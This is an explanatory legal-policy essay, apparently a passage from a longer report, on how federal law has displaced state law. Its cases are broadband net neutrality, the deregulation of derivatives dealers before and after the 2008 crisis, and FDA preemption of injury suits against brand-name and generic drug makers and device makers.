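The FCC's 2024 attempt to restore net neutrality failed in the Sixth Circuit. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, the doctrine that made courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Brand X* had depended on that doctrine. So on January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit interpreted the Communications Act itself and held that broadband is an information service, which meant the FCC could not impose net neutrality rules under Title II, whichever party controlled the agency. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

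The Sixth Circuit's ruling left the state laws in place and probably strengthened them. Williams had argued that the FCC kept a dormant power to regulate broadband under Title II that could support preemption. If the court is right, the FCC has no such power, and the industry cannot follow Nathan's suggestion of asking it to reclassify broadband.

Companies could still argue that Congress itself, by making broadband an information service, barred states from regulating providers as common carriers. The Ninth Circuit has rejected a version of this argument. The provisions the companies cited restrict common-carrier treatment "under this chapter," and the court read those words as limiting only the FCC.

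Disputes over the FCC's power continued in 2026. Congress gave the FCC express power to override state and local barriers to service, but only for telecommunications services. A Minneapolis suburb, in a franchise dispute with a broadband provider, urged the FCC to reject the provider's request for preemption because courts had held that broadband is not a telecommunications service, according to Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*. A cable industry group nevertheless argued that the FCC could use new rules meant to speed up construction to stop states from regulating broadband rates, as Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports.

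The Trump administration has also put pressure on states by announcing that it would withhold broadband funds from those with net neutrality protections, according to Slashdot's *Will California Gut Its Net Neutrality Law* (2026), which summarizes an Ars Technica report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the public to press California's governor to resist, and warned that the funding terms would make the state abandon its broadband affordability laws as well (Trendacosta and Liu, *California*, 2026).

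California later told the federal government that it would accept its $1.8 billion share of the broadband funding but did not believe it had to stop enforcing its net neutrality law, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*. A funding condition offers a state money to stop enforcing its law but does not preempt the law, which remains valid. An administration can therefore seek by contract a result that the FCC could not order.

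### When a decision not to regulate does displace state law

The broadband cases support a narrow rule that an agency that says it has no power to regulate a subject will have trouble forbidding states to regulate it, unless Congress separately gave it the power to preempt. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would therefore first have to find some power over AI developers in the Communications Act. But other federal decisions not to regulate have displaced state law.

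In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced Washington State's ban on oil tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons in Puget Sound, because the federal Secretary of Transportation had the power to limit tanker size there and had chosen not to impose such a ban. The broadband companies relied heavily on *Ray*, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison because the Secretary still had the power to ban large tankers, while the FCC had given up its power over net neutrality.

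The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983). It accepted that a federal decision to leave an area unregulated can preempt state law just as regulation can. But it let Arkansas regulate a rural power cooperative's wholesale rates, because the federal power regulator had left cooperatives alone for lack of jurisdiction and had never decided that their rates should go unregulated. The 2018 order was a harder case because the FCC had lost its authority through a deliberate policy choice. Williams thought that choice should have been enough to preempt state laws.

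In 1994, the Ninth Circuit itself let the FCC block state rules as part of a deregulation. The FCC had required the regional phone companies created by the breakup of AT&T to keep their information services in separate businesses. It later replaced that requirement with looser safeguards and barred states from requiring separation. The court allowed this because the FCC was still regulating the companies and a state separation rule would have undone its safeguards. Congress can preempt state law more broadly than any agency can, as it did when it deregulated the airlines.

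*Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), a Minnesota case, is the hardest to reconcile with the rule. The Eighth Circuit considered cable companies' phone service, an issue its Vonage decision had left open. It held that Charter's version was an information service and that the federal policy of nonregulation displaced Minnesota's rules, although the FCC had never classified the service. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* describes this "preemption via nonregulation" as a long-standing FCC policy.

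The Supreme Court declined to review *Charter* in October 2019, three weeks after *Mozilla*. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the denial but doubted that a mere policy of nonregulation counts as "law" under the Supremacy Clause. *Charter* remains binding on federal courts in the Eighth Circuit's seven states, so a phone company there has a defense against state regulation that broadband providers in California and New York lack.

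## How did derivatives dealers remove state gambling and insurance law?

The broadband companies lost in court because they relied on an agency that had disclaimed its own power. Derivatives dealers, most of them large banks, got Congress to preempt state law by statute. Statutes passed in 1992 and 2000 exempted most of the dealers' business from state gambling law, and a 2010 statute exempted it from state insurance law.

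A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a price, an interest rate or an event. In a swap, a common kind of derivative, two parties exchange payments. For example, an airline can agree with a bank on a reference price of $80 a barrel for oil. When oil costs more, the bank pays the airline the difference, and when oil costs less, the airline pays the bank. Neither side delivers any oil. The airline is hedging, because the bank's payments offset its higher fuel bill when oil prices rise. A hedge fund that buys no fuel could sign the same contract to bet on the oil price.

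### Why state law was dangerous to dealers

Courts used to treat purely speculative derivatives as gambling debts. Stout (2011) explains in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* that judges would not enforce an agreement to pay the difference between two prices unless one party was hedging a real risk. Speculators responded by moving to organized exchanges, Stout writes, where members guaranteed one another's contracts through a clearinghouse, so traders did not need a court to get paid.

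Bucket shops took bets on grain or share prices without buying the grain or shares. The operators often rigged the business in their own favor, according to Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Many states banned the shops, including New York in 1908, the year after a financial panic.

A company that breaks an ordinary state regulation may have to pay a fine. A gambling or bucket-shop law could do more damage to a bank because it could make a derivatives contract unenforceable, letting the customer keep whatever it owed.

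### The exclusive jurisdiction clause of 1974

Federal regulation of derivatives began in 1922 with grain futures. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date. The law that became the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936 covered only farm products until 1974, when Congress extended it to nearly all commodities, including financial ones. Congress also created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures trading on regulated exchanges. The Sixth Circuit recounts this history in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026).

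The clause helped the exchanges because one federal regulator now oversaw them instead of many state ones. But trading futures off an exchange became illegal.

Congress gave some of this power back to the states in a law signed in January 1983. Commodity swindlers were operating away from the exchanges, and the CFTC could not catch them all, so Congress let states apply their own laws to off-exchange trades. *Regulation and Reregulation of the U.S. Financial Markets* calls this an "open season" provision that let the fifty states help the CFTC fight fraud.

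Banks were just starting to sell swaps in large numbers. They negotiated these contracts privately with customers, or "over the counter," so state gambling law still applied. The contracts were also at risk under federal law, because if a court decided that a swap was really a future, it was illegal for not having gone through an exchange.

In 1989 the CFTC tried to reassure the banks with a policy statement that most swaps should not be regulated as futures. But the agency did not yet have the power to legalize off-exchange futures, and its statement did not change state law. In 1990 a federal judge in New York ruled that a widely used type of contract for North Sea oil was a future, even though it was not traded on an exchange.

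### The 1992 exemption power

Congress fixed much of the problem in the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992. The act let the CFTC exempt contracts from the Commodity Exchange Act, including its exchange-trading requirement, without first deciding whether they were futures. The CFTC had to find that an exemption was in the public interest and limit it to "appropriate persons," such as banks, insurers and larger companies. The act also barred states from applying gambling and bucket-shop laws to any contract the CFTC exempted, although states could still enforce their general laws against fraud.

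So a federal decision not to regulate a swap also displaced state gambling law. Congress had written that effect into the statute, but it never did so for the FCC's deregulation of broadband.

In January 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps that met four conditions:

- Both parties were institutions, sizable businesses or individuals with more than $10 million in assets.
- The contract was not one of a class of interchangeable contracts with standardized terms.
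- Each party had considered whether the other could pay.
- The parties did not trade the contract on a system where many participants could accept one another's offers.

The exemption left the legal status of some swaps in doubt. Dealers were writing more and more contracts on similar terms, and some wanted to use electronic trading systems or clearinghouses, which the exemption did not cover. Swaps tied to a particular company's shares or bonds were the hardest case, because a separate law banned futures on most individual securities and Congress had barred the CFTC from waiving that ban.

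### Brooksley Born's questions

Customers soon lost large sums on the exempt swaps. In 1994 Procter & Gamble lost $157 million on swaps and sued its dealer, Bankers Trust, for fraud. The bank settled by forgiving most of what the company owed. That December, Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after losing $1.5 billion on derivatives. Merrill Lynch, which had sold them, paid $400 million to settle claims that it had misled the county, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

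Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. On May 7, 1998, the agency published a concept release, a document used to seek comment before proposing rules. The agency asked whether the swaps market needed more regulation and, if so, what kind. It also observed that some of the contracts were becoming standardized.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day, citing "grave concerns" in a joint statement, according to *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO published records of an April meeting at which Born had already clashed with the other officials over derivatives.

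Their objection was partly legal. If swaps were futures, swaps on individual securities might be illegal, and the CFTC could not exempt them. By raising the question, the CFTC could therefore cast doubt on contracts that dealers had already signed. Greenspan also opposed regulation on principle and told Congress that regulating private deals between professionals was "unnecessary" beyond the checks that banking and securities laws already placed on dealers.

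In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held derivatives on $1.25 trillion of underlying assets with less than $5 billion of its own capital, according to Born's *Foreword* (2011). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared for the financial system and arranged for fourteen of the fund's trading partners to rescue it. A few weeks later Congress passed the moratorium that Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt had requested. It stopped the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps until March 30, 1999, and froze the legal status of existing swaps.

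### The argument for legal certainty

The chairs of the House and Senate agriculture committees had meanwhile asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, to study the issue. Born left the CFTC in 1999, and William Rainer, the new chair, joined the other three in a unanimous report that November. The report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between large parties from the Commodity Exchange Act and from state gambling and bucket-shop laws.

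The industry's main argument was that "legal certainty" would make the market safer. Suppose a food company borrows $100 million at an interest rate that moves with the market. To protect itself against rising rates, it signs a five-year swap with a bank. The company will pay the bank 6 percent a year on $100 million, and the bank will pay the company the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate rises to 8 percent, the bank owes the company $2 million a year, which covers the higher cost of the loan.

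After a year the market rate falls to 3 percent and stays there. The company now owes the bank $3 million a year for four years, or $12 million in all. Its loan has also become cheaper, but its new managers want to avoid paying the bank. Their lawyers argue that the swap is standardized, because the bank signs thousands on nearly identical terms, and so falls outside the CFTC's 1993 exemption. If they are right, the swap may be an illegal off-exchange future, and the state's gambling law applies again.

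The bank probably signed an opposite swap with a second dealer to cancel out its risk, so it still owes that dealer $3 million a year whether or not the food company pays. Only customers who are losing money have a reason to make the argument, and a sharp fall in interest rates would put many customers in that position at once. A ruling in favor of one customer could cause losses across the market.

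The danger that courts would refuse to enforce derivatives contracts was real, although American dealers seem to have lost few such cases. In 1991 Britain's highest court ruled that local councils had no legal power to enter into swaps, and banks lost hundreds of millions of pounds. In the United States, a wealthy surgeon, Laszlo Tauber, refused to pay the dealer Salomon Forex for losing currency trades, arguing that they were illegal off-exchange futures. A federal appeals court ruled for the dealer in 1993. A White House economist later wrote in a memo to the Council of Economic Advisers that it was "unclear" whether the Commodity Exchange Act covered over-the-counter derivatives (Williams 1999, in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*).

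The industry also warned about foreign competition. The FX Committee's *Recommendations for Reform of the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a letter to Congress from a group of currency dealers, argued that reform was critical to American competitiveness. American Banker reported that opponents of Born's proposal said it could drive an $80 trillion business overseas.

Legal certainty is a good argument for making swaps enforceable and stopping states from voiding them. It is a much weaker argument for removing federal supervision, because Congress could have made the contracts enforceable and still required dealers to report them and hold money against losses.

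The Working Group also defended the lack of supervision by arguing that large, sophisticated customers did not need the protections that ordinary investors did, and that most swaps were hard to use for manipulating prices. It pointed out that most dealers were banks or affiliates of regulated brokers, so a federal agency already oversaw them. Yet the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management a year earlier had shown that sophisticated parties could endanger the financial system, and the argument about existing oversight depended on those agencies doing their job.

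### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

Congress adopted most of these recommendations in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed in December 2000 as part of a large spending package. The act removed most swaps between large parties from the CFTC's jurisdiction. It let the SEC pursue fraud in swaps based on securities but otherwise kept the agency from regulating them. A clause now in the U.S. Code also stopped losing parties like the food company from escaping a swap just because the swap failed to meet the terms of an exemption.

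Another clause of the act overrode state and local gambling and bucket-shop laws for these contracts. State fraud laws still applied if they covered business generally.

Congress went beyond the Working Group's advice on some commodities. The group had recommended against a blanket exclusion for goods in limited supply, because traders had sometimes cornered metals and farm markets. The act exempted many energy and metals contracts from most regulation. It also ended a requirement that exchanges' new financial products serve the public interest, according to Better Markets.

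The act was null preemption on a very large scale. Federal banking agencies still examined the banks that dealt in swaps, but no regulator was responsible for the market as a whole. In practice, a dealer outside the banking system could sell as many swaps as buyers wanted.

### Why insurance law did not apply

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer makes regular payments, and the seller covers the loss in a particular bond's value if the borrower defaults on it. In Stout's example, a buyer pays $2,000 for protection on a $100,000 bond.

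State insurance law would have imposed two important limits on this business. Insurers must hold reserves to pay claims, and people can insure only something in which they have a stake, so a driver cannot insure a neighbor's car. But an investor can buy a "naked" credit default swap, which covers a bond the investor does not own.

The 2000 act mentioned gambling and bucket-shop laws but not insurance law. On insurance, the dealers relied largely on a letter from New York's insurance department. A law firm had asked the department in June 2000 whether credit default swaps were insurance, and it answered that naked swaps were not. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and Derivatives* reports that the answer covered only naked swaps, although PropertyCasualty360 (2008) described it as a ruling on all credit default swaps. No state supervised credit default swaps as insurance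 in the years that followed.

### The boom and AIG

Over-the-counter derivatives worldwide covered about $95 trillion of underlying assets at the end of 2000 and $672.6 trillion in June 2008. This measure, called the notional amount, greatly overstates the money at risk. In the interest-rate example, the notional amount is $100 million, but the company owes only $3 million a year. The market value of all the contracts rose from about $3 trillion to about $20 trillion over the same period.

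Credit default swaps grew even faster than other derivatives, from about $6 trillion of underlying debt at the end of 2004 to about $58 trillion three years later. Investors bought them as protection on securities backed by risky mortgages, which made those securities look safer and easier to sell.

The insurance company AIG sold protection on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. The subsidiary was not a licensed insurer, so insurance regulators did not make it hold reserves. It also did not hedge, because its managers were confident that it would never have to pay. The contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself, and both happened. In September 2008 AIG could not meet the collateral demands, and the federal government rescued it, eventually committing more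 than $180 billion.

On September 22, six days after the rescue began, New York Governor David Paterson announced that the state would start regulating some credit default swaps as insurance. Under the plan, only licensed bond insurers could sell "covered" swaps, those whose buyers had a material interest in the underlying security, according to Simpson Thacher's *New York State to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps as Insurance* (2008). The rule was due to take effect on January 1, 2009. Eric Dinallo, the state's insurance superintendent, conceded that New York could not regulate naked swaps, according to Insurance Journal's *New York to Begin Regulating Part of Credit Default Swap Market* (2008).

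The plan would therefore have missed the most speculative part of the market. A swap on a bond that the buyer doesn't own looks more like a bet than insurance, and Congress had blocked state gambling laws from applying to swaps.

New York never enforced its plan. On November 20 Dinallo postponed it indefinitely, citing progress by the President's Working Group on federal regulation, according to Mondaq (2008).

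Insurance regulation might not have prevented the losses. States regulated specialist bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac, which also guaranteed large amounts of mortgage securities and lost their top credit ratings in 2008. New York told them to limit such guarantees in the same order. State law would probably have forced AIG to hold some reserves, but the regulators' record with the bond insurers suggests that they might have set the requirement too low.

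### Did the 2000 act cause the crisis?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to explain the crash, found in its 2011 report that derivatives had contributed in three ways. Credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy mortgage securities, and dealers used the swaps to build further bets on the same mortgages. When house prices fell, uncertainty about which firms owed what to whom spread the panic. The commission called the 2000 ban on federal and state regulation "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis."

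A partisan split limits the report's authority. All six Democratic appointees, including Born, supported it, and all four Republican appointees dissented. Its finding on derivatives also vindicated the position Born had taken in 1998. But some of Born's former opponents had changed their minds too. Lawrence Summers, who had opposed Born as a Treasury official and then chaired the Working Group, told the commission that by 2008 the rules on derivatives were "manifestly inadequate." Greenspan said that credit default swaps "did create problems." Rubin claimed to have agreed with Born all along and blamed the industry's opposition for the lack of action.

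Stout goes further than the commission and argues that the 2000 act was the main cause of the crisis. Stout reasons that a hedge reduces risk because it offsets a loss the buyer already faces, whereas a bet between two speculators creates a new risk, since one of them is sure to lose. The courts and then the Commodity Exchange Act had confined most speculation to exchanges, where clearinghouses limited the damage. Once the 2000 act made private speculation legal and enforceable without restriction, the market grew enormously, and several large firms failed or nearly failed. Stout considers the new risks enough to explain the scale of the crisis. In *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them*, Stout (2009) raised the possibility of treating derivatives as unenforceable gambling contracts again.

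The timing partly supports Stout. The market grew by about 9 percent a year in the two years before the act and about 30 percent a year from then until the peak, according to figures from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks. But ordinary swaps didn't need the 2000 act to grow quickly. Public Citizen reports that the market tripled between 1994 and 1997, when the CFTC's 1993 exemption was in force.

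A contract type's share of the market is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Contracts on interest rates and currencies made up 98 percent of the market at the end of 1998, but they did little damage in 2008, while credit default swaps did much more. Many credit default swaps depended on individual securities, so they were among the swaps that the CFTC could not safely exempt before 2000. Stout's argument is therefore strongest for credit default swaps, the kind of contract that brought down AIG.

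Other critics doubt that derivatives were central to the financial crisis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that ordinary borrowing did most to magnify the losses at Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The commission's own findings partly support this. Some of the big investment banks had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3 percent in asset values could wipe them out.

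Three of the four Republican commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, wrote in a dissent that "not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis" (quoted by ThinkAdvisor, 2011). Their dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, lists ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble and a housing bubble. Britain, Ireland and Spain also had housing bubbles and bank failures, under different rules. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy, and his *Dissenting Statement* accused the majority of looking only for facts that fit its assumptions about deregulation.

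Regulators also failed to use powers they still had. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw all of AIG because AIG owned a savings bank, but the agency did not stop the subsidiary from selling the swaps. The commission rejected the idea that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system. A CFTC with authority over swaps might have done no better, particularly under a chair less worried about them than Born was.

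The 2000 act probably made the crisis worse without being its main cause. Reckless mortgage lending and heavy borrowing would probably have produced a severe crash anyway. But AIG could not have taken on so much risk so cheaply if a federal or state regulator had made it set money aside.

Preemption also contributed to the mortgage problem. The commission found that two federal banking agencies, one of which supervised AIG, had stopped state regulators from curbing abusive lending. The Federal Reserve could have set national lending standards instead but did not do so in time.

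### Federal supervision after 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ended most of the 2000 act's exclusions. Swap dealers must now register with the CFTC or the SEC and report their trades. The CFTC supervises most swaps, while the SEC supervises those based on a single security or a small group of securities.

Many standardized swaps must also go through a clearinghouse, which stands between the two parties and collects collateral as prices move. If AIG had sold its swaps this way, it would have had to pay cash as its losses grew and might have stopped selling much earlier. But Stout warned that the CFTC's power to grant exemptions could weaken the clearing rule. Congress itself exempted companies outside finance that use swaps to hedge, such as the airline in the earlier example.

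Dodd-Frank returned no authority to state insurance regulators. It provided, in the U.S. Code section *Commission operations* (2012), that a swap "shall not be considered to be insurance" and that no state may regulate one as an insurance contract. A similar clause covers swaps based on securities. Congress again displaced state law, but this time replaced it with federal supervision. If states could classify swaps as insurance, a dealer might need a license in each of the fifty states.

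The ban on applying state gambling and bucket-shop laws also survived for contracts that the CFTC exempts. Congress extended the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction from futures to swaps traded on regulated exchanges, and prediction-market companies now cite that change in defending their sports contracts against state gambling regulators. The insurance clause is still in the U.S. Code, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §16*, so New York could not revive its 2008 plan unless Congress changed the law.

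## Why did some drug makers escape state lawsuits and others not?

Derivatives dealers got Congress to write preemption into a statute. Congress overrode state rules on tracking drug shipments, but it never gave prescription drug makers a general preemption clause, so they have had to persuade judges that state law conflicts with federal law. Brand-name companies have mostly failed and generic companies have mostly succeeded, even though they sell the same medicines.

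The state law at issue comes mainly from injury suits. In most states, a patient can sue a drug company for failing to warn of a danger. If a jury finds the warning inadequate, the company has to pay damages, which gives it a reason to change the warning. Courts therefore treat the duty to warn as a state requirement that federal law can preempt.

Since 1938 companies have had to apply to the federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling a new drug, and since 1962 they have had to prove that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA approves the exact text of the label, which for a prescription drug is a long document written for doctors. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In 1962 Congress provided that state law would give way only if there was a "direct and positive conflict" with the federal act. In 1976 it wrote an express preemption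 clause for medical devices, but not for prescription drugs.

### Two patients and one medicine

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's brand of the nausea drug promethazine, directly into a vein. Some of the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm. A jury found Wyeth's warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

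In 2007 a nurse at an Indiana hospital injected promethazine into Debbie Schork's arm. The drug entered an artery, and Schork lost her right hand. *Generic Drugs Prove Resistant to Damage Suits* (Katie Thomas, New York Times, 2012) reports that the hospital had used a generic version. Schork sued Baxter Healthcare, which argued that she could not prove it had made the dose. The judge thought that question could go to trial, but dismissed the case on September 22, 2011, because the Supreme Court had ruled three months earlier that federal law preempted such claims against generic makers. The legal blogger Bexis includes the dismissal in a list of similar rulings.

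Schork received a limited award from a malpractice claim against the hospital and could not go back to her deli job. She told Thomas that a generic is "just a different company making the same thing."

### Why the brand-name maker lost

Wyeth argued that it could not have given Levine's doctors a stronger warning without breaking federal law, because the FDA had approved the label. Companies usually need the FDA's permission before they change a label, but an FDA regulation known as "changes being effected" lets them add or strengthen a warning as soon as they send the agency an application. The FDA reviews the change afterward and can reject it.

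Wyeth replied that the exception covered only "newly acquired information" and that doctors had known about the danger for decades. The Supreme Court answered that the phrase also covers new analysis of old data. Wyeth had learned of an amputation in 1967, and Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 amputations before hers. Wyeth could have studied these cases as they accumulated and warned doctors to use a drip instead of a direct injection. A drip almost eliminates the risk, because the fluid will not flow properly if the needle is in the wrong place.

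FDA approval was not enough to block the lawsuit against Wyeth. A brand-name company needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning, and Wyeth had none.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three dissenters, thought the FDA had already settled the matter. Wyeth had proposed different wording in 1988, and the FDA eventually told it to keep the existing text. Alito pointed out that the physician assistant had ignored at least six warnings already on the label, so a seventh might not have helped. The majority relied on the Vermont courts, which had found that the 1988 wording was no stronger than the old and that the FDA had barely considered the choice between a direct injection and a drip. The majority had the better reading of the record, since even the federal government, which supported Wyeth, conceded that the FDA seemed to have rejected the 1988 wording for formatting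 reasons.

### The FDA's 2006 preamble

Wyeth also argued that suits like Levine's obstructed the purpose of federal drug law. It relied on the preamble, or explanatory text, that the FDA published with a January 2006 regulation on the format of drug labels. There the FDA declared that its approval of a label was both a floor and a ceiling and that, as a result, many failure-to-warn suits were now preempted.

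For several years before the preamble, the FDA under President George W. Bush had filed briefs supporting drug companies in private lawsuits. Daniel Troy, the agency's chief counsel from 2001 to 2004, led that effort and later filed a brief supporting Wyeth for a defense lawyers' group. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main drug industry associations also supported Wyeth, while forty-seven states supported Levine.

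The Supreme Court gave the preamble no weight. Congress had not authorized the FDA to preempt state law, and the preamble was not a regulation with legal force. The justices therefore treated it as an opinion, whose value depended on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it was. It did badly on that test:

- When the FDA proposed the regulation in December 2000, it said that the rule would not preempt state law. States and patients therefore had no chance to comment on the opposite position, which first appeared in the final version.
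- For decades the FDA had treated lawsuits as a useful addition to its own work. In 1998 it described its label requirements as "minimal standards" that states could add to.
- The FDA did not explain why it had changed its mind, or how lawsuits had interfered with its work in the past.

The majority also cited a congressional staff report on objections to the preamble from FDA scientists and career officials, who had warned that it overstated how well the approval process kept labels accurate.

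Unlike the Federal Communications Commission, which had disclaimed its power over broadband, the FDA had ample power over drug labels. Its preemption claim failed because it had announced a conclusion about state law without adopting a rule that state law could conflict with. The Court contrasted this with *Geier*, the airbag case, in which the Transportation Department had held a formal rulemaking and chosen to phase in a mix of safety devices. A lawsuit demanding airbags in every car would have undone that plan. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested in a separate opinion that the FDA might still preempt some lawsuits by issuing a specific regulation stating when states could not require more than the federal label.

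The preamble's influence ended quickly. In May 2009, two months after the ruling, President Obama told agencies to stop claiming preemption in preambles unless the regulation itself provided for it.

### Why the generic makers won

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 allows a company to sell a generic drug without repeating the original trials if it shows that the drug is equivalent to the brand-name version. With few exceptions, the generic must also carry the brand's label. Its maker can use the "changes being effected" process only to match an updated brand label or to follow the FDA's instructions, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Federal Preemption Defense for Generic Drug Manufacturers May Be Short Lived*.

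Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, an often permanent disorder that causes involuntary movements. They claimed that the label should have warned more strongly about long-term use. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. State law required the generic makers to use a safer label, while federal law required them to keep the same label as the brand, so they could not obey both.

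The patients reasonably replied that the companies could have asked the FDA to strengthen the label for everyone, as the FDA itself thought they should have. The majority answered that a company must be able to do what state law requires "independently," without waiting for a regulator's permission, because otherwise judges could nearly always imagine the regulator agreeing and would hardly ever find a conflict. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that generic companies should have to show that the FDA would have refused, just as Wyeth had to. Wolfman and Feldman, in *PLIVA v. Mensing and Its Implications*, noted that the ruling came soon after *Wyeth v. Levine* and asked what was left of the presumption against preemption.

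In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the patient challenged the drug itself. Karen Bartlett had taken generic sulindac, a painkiller, for a sore shoulder. A rare reaction destroyed the skin on about 60 percent of her body and left her nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million. Mutual could not change the active ingredient, because a generic has to match the brand. It could make the product safer only by strengthening the label, and *Mensing* had already held that federal law barred generic makers from doing that on their own.

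The lower court had upheld the award, reasoning that Mutual could have obeyed both laws by not selling sulindac. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, again by five to four, because any company can escape a conflict by leaving the market. The Generic Pharmaceutical Association (2013) filed a brief supporting Mutual.

Within nine months of *Mensing*, more than 40 judges had dismissed cases against generic companies, according to Katie Thomas. Generics filled nearly 80 percent of American prescriptions then and fill about 90 percent now. Many patients take them without choosing to. Camille Baruch's health plan required her to take a generic version of the acne drug Accutane when she was 12. She developed a bowel disease and had to have her large intestine removed. Thousands of people who blamed Accutane for similar illnesses sued Roche, which made the brand-name drug, and several won millions.

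Jay Lefkowitz, who argued *Mensing* for the generic makers, said that generics are cheap because their makers only have to copy, and that monitoring side effects and revising labels would turn them into brand companies with brand prices. Cheap generics do save patients a great deal of money. That is a reason not to make each generic maker repeat the brand's safety work, but it doesn't justify leaving injured patients with nothing. Congress could have funded compensation through a small charge on each prescription, as it had already done for vaccines.

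Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the *Mensing* opinion, acknowledged that the distinction between brand-name and generic makers would make "little sense" to the patients and said Congress or the FDA could change it. In November 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies strengthen warnings on their own, which would have exposed them to lawsuits. The industry objected to the cost, and the FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018. A brand-name maker can also leave the market, as Roche did with Accutane in 2009, and the generic companies that remain cannot strengthen the warning on their own.

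Some patients have sued the brand-name company over a generic it did not make, because it was responsible for the label that the generic copied. Winston & Strawn's *Pharmaceutical Warnings* reports that courts have split on this theory, known as innovator liability. California's highest court accepted it in a suit on behalf of twins whose mother had taken a generic during pregnancy. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted it only for reckless conduct, and West Virginia's rejected it.

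### How a company proves the FDA would have refused

*Wyeth v. Levine* left brand-name companies a defense if they had "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a warning. The Supreme Court explained the "clear evidence" standard in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 patients had sued Merck because their thigh bones broke, often with little or no impact, after they took its osteoporosis drug Fosamax.

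Merck asked the FDA in 2008 to let it add a warning about stress fractures, and the FDA refused in 2009. After a further review in 2010, the agency required a warning about the unusual thigh fractures. Merck argued that the 2009 refusal proved its case. The patients answered that Merck had described the danger badly. A stress fracture is usually a minor crack, and the FDA might have accepted a warning that described the real injury.

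The Court held that a judge, not a jury, should decide the question. The company has to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then refused to approve such a warning through an official action with legal force.

This test gives companies a reason to share safety data with the FDA, because a company that hides data cannot later use the agency's decision as a defense. It also makes the defense hard to win. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against Merck again, finding that the FDA had not ruled out a better-worded warning in its 2009 letter.

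### Medical devices

Makers of approved medical devices can rely on an express preemption clause that Congress passed in 1976. It bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Congress acted after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. Federal law did not then require approval before devices were sold, so California and other states had begun to set up their own approval systems.

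The leading case is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, after the doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the preemption clause barred Riegel's lawsuit. The FDA had reviewed the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding process, averaging about 1,200 hours per device. The company then had to make the device as approved, so a jury that demanded a safer design would have added a new requirement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, doubting that Congress had meant a consumer safety law to take away patients' remedies.

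Most devices reach the market through an easier route, which requires only that the product be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. The easier review took about 20 hours. The Court had ruled in 1996 that it generally did not preempt lawsuits, because the FDA was checking for similarity rather than safety. So device makers had their strongest protection only when the agency had closely examined the particular product.

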